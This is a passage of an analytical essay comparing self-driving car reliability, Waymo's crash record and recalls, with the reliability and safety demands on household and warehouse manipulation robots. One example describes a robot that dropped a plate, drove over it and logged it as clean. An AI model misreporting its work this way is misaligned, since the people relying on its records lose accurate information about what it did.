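The planning fallacy is part of the explanation. GM extrapolated from its current rate of progress, as did Kahneman's curriculum team, which took three to five times as long as its members had guessed. By that standard, Brin's 60% overrun and Musk's fivefold overrun are not extraordinary. But a forecaster who is merely too optimistic should allow more time after several misses, and Musk kept predicting dates about a year away.

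Incentives explain that better. GM and Musk both announced their dates at events for investors, and GM also promised quick profits. Missing a date had few consequences. In 2023, Tesla shareholders sued over Musk's statements about self-driving, but a judge dismissed the suit in 2024, accepting that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. Karpathy told Patel that many of the very short AI timelines he sees come from fundraising and attention-seeking.

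Incentives do not fully explain the optimistic forecasts, because Karpathy had no product to sell in 2014 and still thought self-driving was close. He had generalized too much from one ride. Brin had far more data. He told his audience in 2012 that Google's cars had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention, and that this was "not good enough". At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's today would need about 80 such interventions a week. The cars also needed a human driver in construction zones. Brin knew they were unfinished, but underestimated how long the remaining work would take.

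Musk also understood the gap between a demo and a product, at least in other people's projects. In the 2015 interview with Korosec, he dismissed the self-driving car that the hacker George Hotz had built in a garage. "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," he said, and he warned of billions of unusual cases. He took the outside view of Hotz's car, but he took the inside view of Tesla's when he predicted that it would be self-driving in two years.

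Misread demonstrations and ordinary planning error are enough to explain why the first dates were too early, but incentives best explain why companies kept announcing new dates with the same confidence.

### The robot makers' promises

Robot makers have almost the same incentives as self-driving car companies, since many of them also depend on investors who want to hear that a huge market is close. In July 2024 Musk wrote that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. In April 2026 Tesla was still installing production lines for the robot, Optimus, at its Fremont factory and had not yet unveiled the version it meant to build there, so it will almost certainly miss the 2026 target.

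Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, made a more modest promise in February 2025, saying the company would begin early tests in homes that year. Its robots have since worked in homes, but in unfamiliar ones they still fail almost half the time, far too often for a product. In October 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, with the first deliveries due in 2026. It planned to have remote workers guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Delivering on time would therefore show that 1X can build and ship robots, but not that the robots can do housework alone.

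The boldest promise Brooks cites comes from the chief executive of a humanoid robot company, who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes in four years. The Roomba's maker has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes worldwide, but it has been selling them since 2002, and a Roomba is a far simpler machine.

Several founders, however, played down the hype at an industry event in late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Brooks cites. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs the start-up Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

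Robot demonstrations are also easy to misread, perhaps more so than driving ones. In 2014 Karpathy could sit in the car and watch it handle whatever traffic it met. But in January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoid makers showed robots handling objects on their own only in videos, and used teleoperation whenever they demonstrated this in person.

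## Why the last fraction of reliability took so long

According to Premise 2, self-driving lagged because of the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. Rare failures take a long time to find and fix, and even after engineers fix them, it takes a huge number of miles to show that the car is safe enough to run without a driver.

### Why fixing the commonest failures is not enough

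An invented example illustrates why a long tail slows progress. A car mishandles 111,110 kinds of situation, which fall into the five groups in the table. Each group causes one failure per 1,000 miles, so at first the car fails once every 200 miles.

| Kinds of situation in the group | Each kind occurs once every | Miles between failures after engineers fix this group and those above it |
|---|---|---|
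| 10 | 10,000 miles | 250 |
| 100 | 100,000 miles | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 million miles | 500 |
| 10,000 | 10 million miles | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 million miles | No failures left |

The first ten fixes remove a fifth of the original failures. Removing the second fifth takes 100 fixes, the third takes 1,000, and the fourth takes 10,000. After all 11,110 fixes, the car still fails once every 1,000 miles. That is five times better than at the start, but adding a nine of reliability requires a tenfold improvement. Engineers also wait longer to discover each problem, because a test fleet has to drive about 10 million miles to meet a particular situation from the fourth group once.

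Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, made this argument in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) with two imaginary cars. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Testing turns up every one of them about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Testing turns up about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Both cars started with the same failure rate, so engineers could not tell from the rate alone how much work was left.

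Engineers call the situations that a car handles badly "edge cases". Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines them as whatever the training data underrepresent, however common it is on the road. They include strange objects and new combinations of familiar ones. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, but if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothes, apparently because nobody had trained it on scenes with rain or construction.

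*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that step-by-step improvement cannot handle long tails. A reader replied that a product becomes valuable once its failure rate falls below some threshold, and that the extra investment pays for further improvement. The threshold may be very low, and people tend to underestimate the effort of reaching it. The history of self-driving cars fits the reply better than the essay, since Waymo started carrying passengers while it still had failures to fix.

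### The march of nines

Karpathy uses the phrase "march of nines" for his rule that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. A demo that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He told Patel that his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, or roughly two years per nine. If a product needs six nines, a demo with one nine comes near the start of the project, even if it looks finished.

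Karpathy was recalling his own experience and was unsure of the number. The closest public measure of reliability is the disengagement rate. California requires companies that test with safety drivers to report each time the software fails and hands over control, or the driver has to take control for safety. Google reported about 1,200 miles per disengagement for the period to late 2015. Waymo reported about 5,100 miles for 2016, 11,000 for 2018 and 30,000 for 2020. The rate improved 24-fold in five years, which is 1.4 nines, or one nine every three and a half years.

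Then the figure fell to about 8,000 miles in 2021, when Waymo was testing heavily in San Francisco. The drop probably reflects harder streets, which produce more disengagements, rather than worse software. A company that keeps testing on roads its cars already handle well can report a better number without learning much. Companies also use their own judgement about which takeovers to count, cautious drivers take over sooner than bold ones, and the total counts a harmless handover the same as a near-collision. The reports therefore support only the loose claim that reliability improved by multiples over several years, not that each nine took the same amount of work.

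The long tail implies that each additional nine of reliability takes far more miles than the last. In Perrone's formula, where the failure rate falls as R^(−β), cutting it tenfold requires 10^(1/β) times the total miles, which is 100 times if β is 0.5 and 316 times if β is 0.4. Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail* puts the exponent for deep networks at only 0.05 to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a tenfold improvement would take 10 billion times as much data. Exponents like these usually describe a network's average prediction error, so they do not translate directly into crash rates, and Mobileye sells its own driving systems. But its explanation is reasonable. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* points out that many driving situations have several correct responses, so examples of a rare situation are inconsistent as well as few.

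Karpathy's rule is still plausible because, besides adding miles, engineers improve the sensors, train larger models and simulate situations the cars have rarely encountered. A growing fleet also drives more miles each year, so each nine of reliability might take the same time as the one before, even if it takes 100 times the driving. However, the evidence for the rule is mostly the experience of people who have worked on self-driving cars.

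### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Suppose a car fails at random, at a rate of λ per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3. If a car has driven n miles without failing, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that

λ < 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a car that has driven 3,000 miles without a failure may still fail as often as once every 1,000 miles. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many failure-free miles to confirm.

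In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock worked out what this means for deaths. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as people. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in total.

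That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars' death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because testers would need to observe 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. If they were only 5% safer, it would require 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release and would need other kinds of evidence.

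One substitute is to count injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car matches that rate takes 3.9 million miles without an injury, which their imaginary fleet could drive in two months. Showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles. But a machine might cause fewer injuries than people do without causing fewer deaths.

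Developers can also simulate dangerous situations without hurting anyone, but choosing situations at random wastes most of the effort. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where sudden braking leads to a crash only at distances and speeds near the edge of safe driving. To avoid this waste, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a way to search a simulator for dangerous events and estimate their probability, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Waymo has also reconstructed, in simulation, fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, its first service area. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

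These simulations cover only the situations that someone has put into them. A test car in Australia misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet stay on the ground, and no number of simulated miles without kangaroos would have revealed this error. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) add that engineers who rerun a simulation until the software passes have removed only the bugs that this simulation can find.

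The third substitute is to release the cars in stages, which Kalra and Paddock recommended doing through pilot studies. Waymo did this in the Phoenix suburbs before trying San Francisco. Each stage exposed few people to risk and produced the miles that justified the next. Staged release takes years, so the difficulty of proving the cars safe added to the delay, as did the difficulty of making them safe.

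Waymo's size has now changed the arithmetic. Its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
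|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

At the benchmark rates, a human driver would have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles and a serious one about every 4.8 million. Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be luck. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

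The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for any-injury crashes. It doesn't adjust the rates for the other two types.

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends a good deal on the human benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. The reduction is large everywhere, but it ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human rates differ.

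Waymo's researchers published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. In a statement that Waymo (2026) published, Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions. Critics quoted by Quartz want more independent evaluations, since much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. They also note that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Outsiders can at least check the crash counts, because Waymo must report crashes to the federal regulator and publishes a list that matches the official records.

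Empty cars also complicate the injury comparison, because a crash with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider. Counting airbag deployments avoids this problem, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95% below the benchmark.

A new car full of sensors also has an advantage over the average car on the road. To account for this, a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those of human drivers in general and 90% lower than those of people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The human average still includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study shows that Waymo reduces harm on today's roads, but not how its cars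 compare with a careful, sober driver.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in death rates, so the company publishes no separate comparison for deaths. At the national rate from 2013, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths, too few to distinguish safer driving from luck. Even with no deaths, the upper bound from the rule of three would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human figure. At least two fatal crashes in 2025 involved Waymo's cars, in each case after another vehicle hit the Waymo. With two deaths, the upper bound rises to about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human figure.

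Kalra and Paddock's formula suggests that a fleet with half the human death rate would need to drive about 1.1 billion miles to prove it. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in about four years, or sooner if its fleet grows as planned. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disputes the physician Jonathan Slotkin's comparison of Waymo's results to a clinical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works. Billions of miles is a fair requirement for comparing death rates, but far fewer were enough for comparing injury rates.

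### Failures that appeared at scale

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts a lower average rate of harm as a starting point but not as sufficient proof of safety. A fleet can injure fewer people overall and still make mistakes that few human drivers would make. Waymo's cars made several such mistakes between late 2025 and mid-2026, as the company entered new cities and took passengers onto freeways.

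The first involved school buses. American drivers must stop when a bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded the arm back, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cause was apparently features meant to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles. The recall was a software update, which Waymo had already installed on every affected car when it filed the report in December 2025.

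The update did not fix the problem. In March 2026 Wired reported that a school district had tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses, without success. Koopman cites this as evidence that retraining can fail even when engineers know exactly what is wrong. He suspects that end-to-end learning is the cause, though he admits this is speculation. End-to-end learning produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering, but it may make faulty behaviour harder to remove.

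The second failure involved floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, but NHTSA (2026) noted that the permanent fix was still in development. In the meantime, Waymo updated its maps and kept cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, in effect shrinking the operational design domain. Even so, The Independent's *Why Waymo is pausing freeway rides across US* (2026) reported that Waymo had to suspend service in Atlanta in May after another car stopped in flood water.

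The freeway failures were the most disruptive. Waymo had started offering freeway rides only in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that on 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving there until it had put extra precautions in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day.

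These 13 errors came from a system that was already very reliable by ordinary standards. Waymo told SFist (2026) that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That is about 380,000 passes over the 38 days from the first error to the last, or one listed error per 29,000 passes. A success rate above 99.99% was not enough to keep the cars on the freeway. The rate on freeways alone must have been lower, since many of the 10,000 daily passes are on ordinary streets.

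The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which the seven errors on one day call into question. Human drivers make different mistakes, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a situation that one car can't handle may be too hard for all of them. Koopman told Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that if 98% of cars get something right, a fleet of 1,000 still has a lot of cars in trouble at once. A fleet's record on ordinary days gives little warning of failures like those in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city and many cars failed together.

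Waymo fixed the freeway problem by changing its software and its operations. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, ranked those zones above other freeway hazards and slowed the cars whenever they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. It started installing the update on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return only on 29 July, and Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) named Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles but not Miami, where Waymo had also paused freeway driving.

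The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) counted that recall as Waymo's sixth. In the bus and flood cases, and perhaps some of the freeway ones, the car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly, so better sensors alone would not have helped. Koopman thinks the industry is easily a decade away from catching enough edge cases to do without remote helpers, if it ever can.

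Premise 2 is therefore slightly too strong in saying that companies had to master rare situations before they could offer routine service. Waymo still has not mastered them after more than 271 million miles. It had to make dangerous failures rare enough for the public to ride, and then manage the rest through measures such as restricting where the cars go and having people on call.

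## What a mistake costs in driving and in manipulation

Levine's main objection to the comparison with driving is that most mistakes in manipulation have minor consequences and are easy to correct. A robot that misfolds a shirt can fold it again, whereas Waymo took its cars off the freeways after 13 errors in construction zones. If Levine is right, premise 4 is false for many tasks, since cars had to be so reliable largely because their failures have serious consequences.

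### The correctable-mistake argument

In the 2025 interview with Patel, Levine pointed out that nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but many parents would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised. The child may break a plate. A robot that makes a mistake at such a task can often correct it, finish the job and learn what to avoid next time. A car can seldom learn this way, because its mistakes do harm before anyone can correct them.

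Levine accepts that some manipulation is dangerous. For those tasks, his argument relies on robots having common sense, by which he means the ability to guess what will happen without experiencing it. A model trained on images and text can work out what a "slippery floor" sign implies, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. He therefore expects companies to start robots in a narrow role and widen it as the robots improve.

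He repeated the argument in 2026, in The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine*. He called safety a real problem for robots but not "as much of a hard stop" as for cars, since a company can choose tasks, places and hardware that limit the damage. Robots can start earlier in a structured workplace with trained staff, but they meet less variety there and learn less from each hour than they would in homes. They would have to be much safer before they could start in homes.

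The argument works only if someone or something notices the mistake, and two of Levine's examples show that this is not guaranteed. One of Physical Intelligence's robots was washing plates and keeping a written record of its progress. It dropped a plate on the floor, drove over it and recorded it as clean. Another robot made espresso for 13 hours and wiped up the grounds it spilled, but only because a person told it to clean up. Levine thinks the company could automate those instructions, but so far the robot has shown only that it can correct a mistake after a person notices it.

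### How often a robot can afford to fail

A simple model shows how much the cost of a mistake matters. Suppose a task is worth V after the robot's running costs, the robot fails with probability p, and a failure costs C. Automation pays when V is greater than p × C, so

highest tolerable failure rate = V / C

If a failure also loses the value of the task, the limit is V / (V + C), which is close to V / C when C is much larger than V.

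If washing a plate is worth 10 cents and a broken plate costs $5, a dishwashing robot can break one plate in 50 without losing money.

A jammed packing line is far more expensive. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics, moved 66 containers an hour in a demonstration described in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). If that work would otherwise cost $30 an hour, moving each container is worth about 45 cents. A 2024 Siemens report put the cost of an idle hour at $2.3 million in car plants and, as quoted by VSight, $36,000 in plants that make fast-moving consumer goods. A six-minute jam would then cost $3,600 in a consumer-goods plant, so one jam every 8,000 containers would cancel out the value of the robot's work. In a car plant the same jam would cost $230,000, and one every 500,000 containers would be enough to cancel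 it out.

Those figures are probably too high for a typical line, because Siemens sells systems that predict breakdowns, which gives it an incentive to report high costs, and because a short jam need not stop a whole plant. ABB's *Industrial downtime costs up to $500,000 per hour* found that 83% of the decision-makers it surveyed put the cost of downtime at $10,000 an hour or more. At $10,000 an hour, the tolerable rate would be one jam every 2,200 containers.

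American regulators assign official dollar values to injuries. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values preventing one death at $9.6 million in 2015 dollars. Earlier guidance from the department values an injury as a fraction of that, from 0.003 for a minor one to 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. A serious scald would therefore cost about $1 million. The department has since updated its figures, so the limits below would be somewhat stricter today, and stricter still if children's lives counted for more. The US consumer-safety regulator valued children's lives at twice the adult figure from 2024 until February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

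| Failure | Assumed value of the task | Cost of one failure | Highest tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken plate | $0.10 | $5 | 1 in 50 |
| Six-minute jam, consumer goods | $0.45 | $3,600 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Six-minute jam, car plant | $0.45 | $230,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Minor scald while carrying a hot meal | $1 | $29,000 | 1 in 29,000 |
| Serious scald while carrying a hot meal | $1 | $1 million | 1 in 1 million |
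| Fatal fall onto a child while tidying a room | $1 | $9.6 million | 1 in 9.6 million |

The tolerable failure rate varies by a factor of almost 200,000 among manipulation tasks. A robot that is 99% reliable is good enough to wash plates, but it would need to be 99.9999% reliable to carry hot meals past children.

Learning by trial and error also costs less when failures are cheap. If a robot had to fail 10,000 times to master a task, the total would be $50,000 if each failure broke a plate and $10 billion if each caused a serious scald. Developers of self-driving cars avoided the equivalent cost in crashes by putting a safety driver in each car, but they had to pay that driver for every hour of experience the car gained.

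### Why driving has a stricter bar than break-even

In the same model, suppose that doing without a driver is worth $1 a mile. If deaths were the only cost, a robotaxi would break even at one death every 9.6 million miles, nearly ten times the rate on American roads, which is about one every 92 million miles. Counting injuries lowers that multiple, perhaps to two in the cities where Waymo operates, but on these figures a car slightly less safe than a human driver would still be worth running.

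The public would not accept that car. People compare a robotaxi with the human driver it replaces, and those it injures may be pedestrians who gain nothing from the ride. A single crash can also cost a company far more than the official price of the injury. GM closed Cruise about a year after its dragging accident, though Brooks notes that Cruise had not been fully open about its safety problems.

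Household robots would probably face a similar bar. If 100,000 robots each carried 20 hot meals a day, the break-even rate would mean two people seriously scalded every day. No company could defend that by saying the meals were worth more than the injuries.

### What each machine does when it is unsure

The harm a mistake does also depends on whether the machine can stop safely. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state, and for most machines that means switching off the motors.

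A car can brake and stay still without falling over, but it may stop in a bad place. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymos blocked busy junctions while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Pulling over can be worse than stopping. After the collision, the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while moving to the side of the road.

An arm on a heavy wheeled base is easier to stop, because the base stays upright without power and brakes can hold the joints. Baxter, a two-armed factory robot from Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics, had a braking circuit that needed no power. When the motors lost power, the sinking arms turned them, and the current this generated acted as a strong brake, so an arm could not drop quickly onto someone beneath it. A robot's gripper must also keep hold of its load, since a robot that has stopped moving can still drop a pan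 of boiling water.

A two-legged robot balances by constantly adjusting its motors, so cutting the power makes it fall. The average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE. The report warns that a falling humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

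Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that an earlier version of its Digit robot relied on a safety controller outside its body, and fell whenever it had trouble communicating with the controller. Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a Category 1 stop, which cuts power to the motors only after the robot has come to a controlled halt. This works if the fault is a lost radio link or a bad command from the main software, but it helps much less if the fault is in a leg motor or a balance sensor, because the robot needs those parts to stop without falling.

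Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is also designed to avoid needing an emergency stop near people. It detects them and stops or sits down before they get too close, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling leaves the robot less far to fall, but it takes time, and a toddler can come round the corner faster than a trained warehouse worker.

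### Stoves, stairs and children

Levine's example of the dishes leaves out the hazards that make parents keep young children away from other chores. A home also has a stove, stairs, bleach and people too young or too frail to get out of the way.

Brooks argues that full-size walking humanoids are unsafe near people whatever task they are doing. When such a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors pump energy into its legs to recover. If it falls anyway, the legs can swing freely with that energy and hit whatever is nearby. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that the energy pumped into the legs rises at least as much. The energy of the fall rises sixteenfold, because the robot also falls twice as far. Brooks therefore thinks the small humanoids that people stand next to at shows are poor evidence about the safety of full-size ones, and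 he advises staying three metres away from those.

Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making their robots lighter or softer. Prather and Keller found that nearly all humanoids have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. One of the two exceptions was 1X, the maker of NEO. Brooks objects that a light robot cannot carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed, and companies give elderly care as one of their main reasons for building humanoids.

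Brooks predicts that walking humanoids will remain unsafe for close contact with people through 2035 unless someone invents new mechanical systems. Agility promises only that Digit 5 can share a space with people "at a safe distance", without barriers, which does not contradict his prediction. Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal also calls legged robots less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled ones. Putting a robot on wheels would avoid most of Brooks's objection, but the robot could not climb stairs.

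Wheels don't prevent hazards that depend on context. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) gives examples in which every movement is gentle and the result is still dangerous. A robot might mix bleach with ammonia, leave a blanket on a heater, serve peanuts to someone with an allergy or hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. Engineers know how to keep an arm from hitting a person because they can describe a collision in terms of positions and forces. But they cannot list every dangerous combination of objects and people, so a kitchen robot faces a long tail of hazards, as a self-driving car does.

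These hazards are a particular problem for Levine's argument because the harm often comes later. One of his robots couldn't open a drawer, so it put the kitchen utensils in the oven. Levine described this as a childlike mistake, and it was harmless at the time. If nobody noticed, the harm would come when someone next turned the oven on. The robot would not have corrected its mistake, and it might never connect the two events and learn from them.

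Common sense should prevent many such errors, and today's models have far more of it than the software of 2009. But a robot doing a dangerous task has to apply it almost every time, and Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot may produce a sensible plan and then act against it. A robot can also ask a person for help when it is unsure, but it will not be unsure in every dangerous situation, and if it asks too often it overwhelms the people helping it. It will also miss hazards it cannot sense, as when a robot that cannot smell fails to notice that milk has gone off.

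### Safety standards and reported injuries

No finished safety standard deals specifically with walking robots. ISO acknowledged in the proposal for a new standard that ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, does not cover the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that need active balance, and ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover factories.

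The new standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), should fill that gap. A working group began developing it in July 2025, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. By June 2026, ISO had it at the committee draft stage. Humanoid Liability estimates that it will be published in 2027, but Automation World reports that the process takes three to four years, which would mean 2028 or 2029. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For homes, a revised version of ISO 13482 was in ISO's final approval stage in June 2026. The 2014 version tells manufacturers to minimise the risk of falling, but refers them to wheelchair standards for tests.

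Writing a good test for a robot's balance is hard. For industrial arms, ISO 10218 requires the most important safety functions to fail dangerously less than once per million hours. That measure suits a brake, which wears out or breaks at a fairly steady rate. But a humanoid may keep its balance for months on a flat floor and then fall the first time it steps on a toy, even though every part is working properly. Prather and Keller found no standard method for testing whether a robot can recover its balance safely. They recommend borrowing from the car industry, which has a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction.

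In June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at a robot show in China kicked a small child in the stomach. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reported that engineers described the robot as working "as intended". Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, called the kick accidental and wrote that the incident ended well. In August, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw sparks (Landymore, 2026, *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen*). In September, Москва 24's *Гуманоидный робот атаковал инженера во время испытаний в Китае* (2026) reported that a humanoid had struck an engineer during tests.

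These stories show that the risk is real, but we can't calculate an injury rate from them without knowing how many hours humanoids spend near people. If an hour of housework is worth $20, the break-even rate for serious injuries is one per 50,000 hours. Agility's Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. By the rule of three, even 65,000 hours without an injury would show only that the rate is below about one per 22,000 hours, which is not enough to establish that they meet the break-even rate. Earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so their record is weak evidence of how safe they would be in a home.

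### Where the objection succeeds

Levine's objection holds for tasks where a mistake does little damage, a person or system soon notices it, and the robot can stop without hurting anyone. Folding laundry, sorting parcels, packing boxes and washing unbreakable dishes meet these conditions if the robot is on a stable base and away from children. Driving never offered a useful starting job that met them, so robots doing these tasks could enter service at much lower reliability than a robotaxi and collect experience sooner.

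Starting with a narrow task does more to limit the damage from strange situations than to prevent them. Levine himself recalls that engineers in the 1990s hoped to simplify driving by putting magnetic sensors along highways, and that the plan failed because rubbish and people still got onto the road. A laundry robot will also meet strange situations, such as a phone in a pocket or a cat in the basket. Ruining the phone would cost a few hundred dollars, but washing the cat could kill it, so the robot has to recognise a cat every time.

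The objection fails for cooking, carrying hot liquids near children and lifting frail people. It also fails for today's full-size walking robots in close contact with people, even when they are only folding towels. Mistakes in these uses are as harmful as mistakes in driving, or nearly as harmful, so premise 4 still holds for them.

A robot that runs a whole household has to do both low-risk and dangerous chores, and mistakes in the dangerous ones account for most of the expected cost. If it washes 50 plates a day and breaks 1% of them, at $5 each, the breakage costs $2.50 a day. If it also carries two pans of boiling water a day, and one pan in 10,000 causes a serious scald costing about $1 million, the expected cost is about $200 a day. The owner could avoid nearly all of the scald cost by keeping the robot away from the stove, much as Waymo keeps its cars off flooded roads. The robot would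 then be useful years before it could cook, but it would not yet be the autonomous housekeeper for which Levine gave his five-year estimate.

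## How reliable manipulation robots are now

Robots doing low-risk chores can acceptably fail far more often than cars, but they must still succeed often enough to be worth running. Premise 3 is that manipulation is at the demonstration stage. Companies have published enough success rates to check this, and the answer depends mostly on whether a robot repeats one job at a fixed workstation or works somewhere new.

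### What a video can show

One success on video is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, because a robot with that rate would still succeed on one attempt in 20. Ten successes in a row would raise this lower limit to 74%, and 50 in a row would raise it to 94%. These limits hold only if the company shows every attempt and the attempts vary as much as the real work does.

Levine told The Peterman Pod that generalization is "a property of many trials, not of one trial". A backflip looks more impressive than picking up a cup, but the robot may have practised the backflip millions of times and never handled that cup. He approves of long recordings and of Figure's livestream of a robot sorting packages because viewers can watch many attempts. The livestream doesn't show how the robot handles anything other than the packages on that conveyor belt.

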